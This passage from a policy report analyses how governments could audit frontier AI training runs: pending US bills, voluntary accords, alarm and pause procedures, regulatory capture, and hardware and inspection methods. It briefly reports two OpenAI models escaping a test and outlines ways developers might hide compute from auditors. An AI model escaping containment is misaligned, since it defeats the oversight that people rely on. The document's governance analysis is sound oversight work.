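Massachusetts may go further by requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026) reports that the state's Senate voted for this requirement in July. The House version of the bill doesn't include it, and the proposal dies unless both chambers agree by 5 January. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that, up to June 2026, modest state laws that mirrored industry practice had passed while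 the strictest proposals had failed.

### Federal agreements

Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre assess early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models 30 days before public release. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that an earlier draft had specified 90 days. Either period would usually begin after most of the training was over.

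President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later legislation, according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

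The Accord has had at least one practical consequence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Developers that choose and pay their own auditors recreate the arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat (Section 3). In a September letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups had already objected that voluntary commitments provide only as much access as the companies allow, and argued that audits should be mandatory and independent.

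### Proposals in Congress

Three bills would turn some of these agreements into legal duties. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with four other members (*Congress moves at tech pace*), and Trahan has since revised it.

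None of the three bills is law. Any that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

The table compares the bills with the principles for legislation that Anthropic's chief executive set out in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. A dash means Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills gives no detail on the point.

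| Test | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations do the checking | Independent organisations do the checking | Outside evaluators inside companies |
| Continuous or occasional | Continuous presence, with tests before internal or public use | Approval before each release | Continuous in the June draft, with reports at least twice a year | Continuous |
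| Access during training | Probably, through the evaluators | — | — | Yes, including training processes |
| Power to stop a run | Emergency halt orders; limits on the growth of capabilities | Can refuse approval for release | Can block dangerous models | Government could block risky training |
| Publication | More transparency from companies | — | — | Evaluators report incidents |

The SAFE AI Act would be the most useful to an auditor of training runs. It would let the testing centre require companies to set and keep limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on inputs to development such as compute. Nobody can enforce a limit on compute without knowing how many chips each run uses, so the clause could create a legal need for the chip-hour accounts described in earlier sections. The power to halt a run is less certain, because Jacobs describes an emergency authority "to stop dangerous models",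 which fits a finished model better than one still in training.

MONITOR's licence applies at release, so a developer could train a model and use it internally before applying. SAFE closes that gap by requiring tests before internal use. Amodei's principles come closest to regulating training directly. He also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An embedded evaluator could check whether they waited by using job records and interviews.

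Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start, although the emergency orders would be available almost immediately. If major releases stay about 110 days apart, a developer could release five models in those 18 months.

Publication is the least developed part of these plans. A company's own transparency report does not replace a published list of refusals like Transluce's (Section 9). The bills also don't specify how officials would count chips. An earlier Senate bill, introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, calls for a plan that would include "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware, according to the text on congress.wiki. The bill calls only for proposals, so the monitoring itself would need another law.

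### What should follow an alarm

A legal right to inspect is of little use if nobody has decided what to do when a monitor raises an alarm. Most alarms will be false. The daily power test in Section 5 would produce about 54 false alarms a year at 99 data centres. If there were also one real violation a year, and the monitor detected it, only 1 in 55 alarms, or about 2%, would be real.

Asking the developer to explain an alarm takes little effort and can raise that figure. Suppose that honest developers can explain 95% of the false alarms, and that a cheating developer can explain away 10% of the real ones. On average, 2.7 false alarms and 0.9 real ones remain each year, so an unexplained alarm has a 25% chance of being real. If a targeted inspection is equally good at telling honest cases from dishonest ones, an alarm that remains after both steps has about an 86% chance of being real. These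 error rates are assumptions, and a regulator would need to measure its own.

A pause is justified when

p > c / (c + h)

where p is the probability of a violation, c is the cost of wrongly pausing an honest run, and h is the harm from letting a prohibited run continue during the investigation. If the harm is ten times the cost, the regulator should pause a run once p passes 9%. That rules out a pause after the alarm alone, at 2%, but supports one after an unsatisfactory answer, at 25%. The pause should therefore come before the inspection, or at the same time. A regulator that inspects first gives a cheating developer time to finish.

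A reasonable timetable might look like this:

| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the developer | The auditor's duty officer | Answer within 24 hours |
| Pause | A named senior official at the regulator | Decision within another 24 hours; lapses after seven days unless a judge extends it |
| Targeted inspection | The same official | Inspectors on site within 48 hours of the pause |
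| Penalty | A court or panel separate from the investigators | Months, with a right of appeal |

The run would stop within two days of the alarm. Two days is about 2% of a 90-day run but 15% of the K2 model's post-training. Twenty-four hours seems long enough to find a job log, given that OpenAI gives its own staff 30 minutes to clear a serious alert. Failure to reply should count as an unsatisfactory answer.

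Since the question also warns a cheating developer, the auditor should ask for records whose hashes it already holds, so that it can detect any later changes. A pause delays an honest developer, but the software can save a checkpoint first, and the chips can do other declared work in the meantime.

Existing proposals divide these decisions differently. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July after two OpenAI models escaped a test. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. It would also require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models, which any pause depends on.

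The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act relied on the courts instead. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a judge to block it, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the bill. Requiring a judge's approval protects against abuse better than letting an official act alone, but a contested hearing could last longer than the training run. Letting an official act first and having a judge review the order within a week would preserve most of that protection.

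Penalties should require a proven violation or obstruction, such as withholding logs, and not just an alarm. A fine leaves a prohibited model in its developer's hands. Regulators could also order the developer to delete the model, but this works only if inspectors can find every copy. The US Federal Trade Commission set a precedent in 2021, when it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete models trained on improperly obtained data.

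### Capture by the companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the people or rules meant to restrain it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that this would happen to embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without that backing would be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. Karpf adds that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and that an evaluator working alongside its staff for a fifth of that pay will eventually apply for one.

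Most of these objections are reasons to make access compulsory and pay evaluators more, rather than reasons not to use them. Paying 30 evaluators $1 million each would cost a manageable $30 million a year, or $6 million for each of five developers. A regulator could collect that from the developers as a fee and assign the evaluators itself, as Section 3 suggests for auditors.

Companies can also influence the law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers by October. Under it, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. In *Anthropic's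 weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that the draft would arguably make it harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release.

A threshold of imminent harm would be especially unsuitable for training runs, because an unfinished model that nobody uses rarely poses an imminent risk. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. By November, Amodei was arguing that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can add to, and that complying with it should not shield companies from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). That is a considerable improvement, but lawmakers should still judge Anthropic by the bill text it supports.

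### Smaller firms, trade secrets and surveillance

Audits have fixed costs, which are a greater burden on small companies. A compute threshold solves most of this problem by exempting smaller training runs. For example, pre-training the largest K2 model took 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below both the European and Californian thresholds. For a company at California's $500 million revenue line, the cheapest audit described in *Frontier AI Auditing* would cost up to $600,000, or about 0.1% of revenue. A $5 million audit would cost 1%, which is a significant expense. Regulators could reserve the most expensive checks for the largest runs.

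Developers have better reason to worry about trade secrets, since inspectors remember what they see. Technical protections can limit what inspectors see (Section 6), and the law can punish leaks. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorisation already face dismissal and up to a year in prison. SB 53 lets companies redact secrets from published documents, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Banks and nuclear plants also have secrets and are still inspected, so secrecy is a poor reason to refuse an inspection, though it is a good reason to restrict publication.

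Monitoring can also expose people who have nothing to do with training. Network taps could reveal users' conversations with a model, and searches of electricity records cover households and businesses. In November 2025, a California judge ruled that Sacramento's utility, whose search for cannabis growers is described in Section 7, broke state privacy law by sharing customers' data in bulk with police. A law on AI monitoring should limit collection to sites above a set power use, require a warrant or similar order for anything more detailed, and forbid officials to use the data for other purposes. These limits would make small hidden sites harder to find, and legislators should openly accept that drawback.

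### Who controls the monitors

An agency that can see every large training run and pause any of them would hold a lot of power. It could delay a company that had offended the government, favour a rival or pass commercial secrets to the military. Licensing increases the danger, because officials can harm a company just by not answering its application.

PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published on 8 November, reported that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is supposed to be an independent division of the department. An informal reporting line is harder to challenge than a written order because it leaves little for Congress or a court to examine, though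 it doesn't prove that anyone has changed a test result.

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the same White House prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Political control could therefore lead to lenient inspections as easily as to harsh ones. All three bills in Congress would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, so none would free inspectors from political control.

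The Washington Examiner piece defends private verifiers as one alternative, arguing that adequate tests don't exist yet and competing organisations could develop them faster. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) replies that, with only about five frontier companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent. It also warns that the strength of a federal approval requirement depends on the testing centre's staffing. An understaffed centre would have to approve models it hadn't properly examined or delay them for reasons unrelated to safety.

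Dividing the work would offer more protection than choosing either side. Private or government evaluators could collect the evidence, an official with a fixed term could order a short pause, and a judge could decide whether to extend it. The law could require written reasons for every order and a log of every contact between the White House and the inspectors. State attorneys general could keep their right to go to court if the federal agency did nothing. A government determined to misuse the system might still get around these rules, but it would need more people to cooperate, and more of them would be free to object in public.

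## Which methods depend on physical infrastructure

An auditor's options on the first day depend on what each method physically requires. For example, a law can give inspectors access to a data centre, but it can't make the chips inside keep trustworthy logs. The table groups the methods by whether they need new or changed chips, need devices or guards at the data centre, work from outside, or need only records and people.

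| Group | Method | Access required | Can existing sites add it? | Whom the auditor must trust | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip logs and attestation | A sample of chips, to look for tampering | Only if the chips have secure firmware | Chipmaker | Needs research |
| Chips | Timed location checks | A network connection to each chip | Yes, if the chip holds a secret key | Chipmaker | Nearly ready, but a stolen key defeats them |
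| On site | Power meters | Power cables and reference recordings | Yes | Whoever guards the meter | Tested on single chips and in simulations |
| On site | Network taps and gateways | Every cable leaving the site | Yes on optical links, not yet inside racks | Guards and equipment makers | Parts exist; nobody has built a full gateway |
| On site | Secure processors beside chips | Every server, briefly | In principle | Makers of the processor and enclosure | Needs research |
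| On site | Chip counts, seals and cameras | Entry to the building | Yes | Inspectors | Ready |
| Outside | Satellite and heat images | None | Yes | Image analysts | Ready for sites above about 10 megawatts |
| Outside | Grid electricity records | The utility's data | Yes | Utility | Usable for screening |
| Outside | Chip sales and customs records | Data from factories, sellers and customs | Fully for new chips only | Factories, sellers and customs offices | Usable, with gaps |
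| Outside | National intelligence | None | Yes | The agency | Ready |
| Records and people | Cloud billing records | The cloud company's files | Yes | Cloud company | Ready |
| Records and people | Replay of training records | Records, checkpoints and neutral computers | Yes, for future runs | Whoever runs the neutral computers | Prototypes on small models |
| Records and people | Embedded evaluators and interviews | Offices, staff and internal systems | Yes | The host company, for a full list of sites | First trials |
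| Records and people | Whistleblowing | A safe channel to staff | Yes | The informant | Ready |

Methods that locate chips, count them or rely on people disclosing what they know are ready now, but methods that would show what the chips computed are still in trials or research.

### Three published classifications

Wasil and colleagues grouped ten methods by whose consent they require. A government can use five on its own. Three require the suspected country to admit inspectors, and two require an agreement on how manufacturers build chips.

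Baker and colleagues instead identified six sets of methods, or "layers", each of which should be able to answer all four questions from Section 1 on its own. The layers are security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by function (monitoring, verification or enforcement) and by how close they are to use.

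| Method | Wasil and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centres | Needs the host's consent | A supplement when searching for hidden chips | Ready now |
| Power measurement | A government can do it alone | Part of a full layer, with unsolved problems | Ready for coarse detection |
| Whistleblowers | A government can do it alone | A full layer | Not included |
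| Network taps | Not included | A full layer | No separate entry |

Some of these disagreements come from judging methods by different criteria. Ansari calls inspection ready because it requires no new inventions. Baker and colleagues rank it lower because inspectors can't visit hidden sites they don't know about.

The two papers describe different whistleblower schemes. A foreign government can offer rewards and asylum without anyone's permission. Baker and colleagues want employees to meet the auditor in person at regular intervals, so that a government can't cut them off, but this requires the host's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues suggest similar meetings as a remedy for blocked channels, so the category they put whistleblowing in fits only the simplest kind of programme.

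Ansari differs from Baker and colleagues on power meters because they have different tasks in mind. Ansari means noticing that a site uses a great deal of electricity, while Baker and colleagues want sensors to help account for nearly all the computation. The autumn 2026 studies in Section 5 support the caution about measuring amounts of computation. They also measure how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms, which Ansari pointed out in April that no published study had done.

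None of the three classifications has a separate category for embedded evaluators. The closest entries are inspections of AI developers, in Wasil and colleagues' list, and staff interviews, in Baker and colleagues' layers.

### Methods that rely on other methods

Replay requires computers that both sides trust, as well as records, and chips of the kind the operator uses may have hidden flaws (Section 6). One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip on other hardware costs roughly 10,000 times as much as using the chip, so it is practical only for very small samples. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could instead convert its code to run on the auditor's hardware.

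A developer can hide other work even when a replay succeeds. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a developer that declares 10²⁵ operations while its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. A developer could claim to have repeated calculations that it skipped, and use the 5 × 10²⁴ operations for something else. The replay would give the same result either way, and the hidden work could use more than twice as many operations as pre-training the K2 Team's largest model.

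Cloud records depend on accurate hardware readings. A bill shows how long a customer rented a chip, but counters inside the chip record how hard it worked. Ansari notes that firmware can access these counters and that manufacturers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. This is a small problem when a cloud company checks a customer who can't change the firmware, but when the cloud company itself is under suspicion, the auditor needs a separate measurement.

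Taps between chips are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key, and sharing it may weaken the site's security. Before inspectors could rely even on chips designed to refuse prohibited work, they would have to find the factories that make chips without this lock and the older chips already in use.

Embedded evaluators also depend on other methods, such as sales records or satellite images, to find a data centre missing from their host's list (Section 9).

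These shared needs make the six layers less independent than they look. Suppose that two checks each have a 70% chance of detecting a violation at a listed site. If they fail independently, together they have a 91% chance of detecting it. But if both rely on the same list of sites, and the list has a 30% chance of omitting the site, the combined chance falls to 64%. Adding more checks that use the same list could not raise it above 70%.

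### Access instead of technology

Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. They give several examples:

- Inspectors can count chips and check serial numbers instead of waiting for chips that prove their own location.
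- Inspectors can read the code running on the chips instead of waiting for a tamper-proof monitor.
- Inspectors can watch some approved work and record its power draw, after which a meter can check later work without anyone reading code again.
- As a last resort, the operator can cut the power to its chips while inspectors watch.

The argument still holds. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure on-chip mechanisms were at least two years away. In April 2026, Ansari still classed the most secure versions as needing research, whereas inspectors could have been counting chips throughout that time. MIRI accepts in its March 2026 *Summary* of the work that inspections would need a tighter and more detailed agreement between countries. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, so it is willing to ask governments for more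 access than most would now consider.

Inspections compromise secrecy most when inspectors read code. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of this information, in some possible futures, to that of the locations of nuclear weapons. They suggest, among other measures, that inspectors live on site and have limited communication with their home country. Harack and colleagues consider such isolation unworkable in most situations (Section 6). Even inspectors who accepted it might struggle to confirm that the code they read was the code running on the chips.

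Staffing is also expensive. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five full-time people, since a year has 8,760 hours and a person works perhaps 1,750 of them. Two posts at each of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers would need about 990 inspectors, more than three times the IAEA's core group. If each inspector cost $500,000 a year, the low end of senior engineers' pay at leading AI companies, the total would be almost $500 million. Guards who only watched doors and counted chips would cost much less. By comparison, the New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side 18 inspections a year, according to Wasil and colleagues.

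Some kinds of access reveal much less. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the links between chips (Section 6), with fast links inside groups of, for example, 128 chips and slow links to everything else. Inspectors would check the network equipment and install cameras without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart thought this could be ready in less than a year. Ansari considers the same restriction speculative if manufacturers build it into chips, but achievable in the near term if outside equipment imposes it.

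Giving inspectors access works well in place of technology that locates chips at known sites. It can also replace technology that shows what those chips compute, but with more serious drawbacks. Access doesn't help find undeclared sites. Rival governments have the greatest need for checks on each other, but they are also the most reluctant to let inspectors read their code.

### How long training will stay in large data centres

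Most on-site methods work best when training happens in a few large buildings. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, including the spread of chips and of methods for training at many sites. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, has in mind a ban on training above a compute limit. Such a ban requires stricter monitoring than a duty to report large runs, so some of these changes would weaken a reporting rule less.

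Relatively few large data centres now hold the vast majority of AI computing power, but Barnett points out that even a small share held elsewhere can be enough to be dangerous. If 1% of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were outside large sites, those 200,000 H100 equivalents, working together at the speed assumed in Section 1, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks.

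Today's concentration of large training runs in a few big data centres is also weak evidence about where a prohibited run would take place, because developers have had little reason to hide their runs. Scher and Thiergart expect this concentration to continue while large runs are unrestricted, but they expect cheaters to spread their runs across many sites once restrictions apply. A dishonest developer may therefore avoid large sites even if honest developers keep building larger ones for years.

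**Training across distant sites.** Ansari cites work showing that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one of these runs, INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

By a rough calculation, if the K2 Team's largest model trained on 2,000 chips for a month, it would update about every six seconds. At two bytes for each of its 379 billion weights, a full set of corrections takes up about 760 gigabytes. Two sites exchanging a full set at every update would need a link of about one terabit a second. If they exchanged a set every 38 minutes instead, they would need only 2.7 gigabits a second, which commercial fibre connections can carry.

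Nobody has shown that a frontier model would train well with so few exchanges. Barnett reports that frontier companies and smaller groups were still publishing improvements in 2026.

This trend most weakens auditing that relies on devices and guards at data centres, because the auditor needs them at many more sites. It also makes satellite searches and the records of any single cloud company less useful. Chip logs are affected least, since they stay with the chip wherever it goes.

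Strict limits on bandwidth may hold up better than critics expect. At four bytes a token, a group of 128 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second sends out only about 8 megabits a second. A limit of 10 megabits a second would allow that output, but sending one full set of corrections would take a week. A developer would have to compress the corrections heavily to get around the limit. A limit loose enough for images or video would be much easier to exploit.

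Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of clusters too small to monitor. Internet providers could also look for suspicious transfers between sites, though a competent adversary might disguise them.

**Reinforcement learning with little communication.** The chips that generate attempts at tasks (Section 1) don't need to exchange corrections with one another, so they can be far from the chips that update the weights. In 2025, Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, trained a model with 32 billion weights this way, using outside contributors' chips, connected over the internet, to generate the attempts.

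Reinforcement learning makes power meters and bandwidth limits less effective at sites declared as inference-only, where they otherwise work best. Such a site can generate answers that are used to train a model elsewhere. Its chips would be doing inference, so a power meter would have no training rhythm to detect. A gateway is more likely to detect the activity, because the site would keep receiving new weights, whereas an ordinary service loads a finished model and keeps it for some time.

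**Falling compute needs.** Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The wide range shows that the effect is hard to predict, but even a threefold annual drop is fast for an inspection agency to keep up with.

According to Section 7, a 10-megawatt site could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 290 days. If training methods improve threefold each year and chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, then after three years a developer could train an equally capable model in the same time with about 90 kilowatts. Hardware drawing that much power would fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. If methods instead improved 60-fold each year, the power needed would fall to roughly that level in about one year.

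As dangerous models take less compute to train, satellite images and electricity records are weakened most, because they depend on a site's size. Compute thresholds in cloud records also miss more dangerous runs. Chip tracking and chip logs work for longer, but they too would fail if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Barnett classes this fall in compute requirements as almost impossible to reverse. Reversing the spread of chips and of distributed training would be difficult but more feasible, and a monitoring system that somebody has learned to defeat could be repaired.

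Baker and colleagues accept that no inspection system can keep a fixed capability out of reach forever. They see its purpose as monitoring the most advanced models so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. A threshold that rises with the frontier (Section 3) would suit that purpose.

Interviews and whistleblowing work because large projects involve many people who could reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, a prohibited run will need fewer people. Managers, builders and maintenance workers would still be needed, but many of them might not know what the chips were training. Baker and colleagues suggest training the AI systems that do the engineering to refuse to help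 with violations and to report them. A developer could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation.

Chip tracking and any plan to build monitoring into new chips depend on there being only a few manufacturers, so both would become harder as more companies make chips. Ansari sketches one scenario in which governments lose this advantage by about 2032 and another in which they keep it until about 2036, though both dates are rough judgements. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in monitoring would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers had started in April 2026, the chips would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. In the earlier scenario, governments might therefore lose their leverage over manufacturers before enough chips had built-in monitoring.
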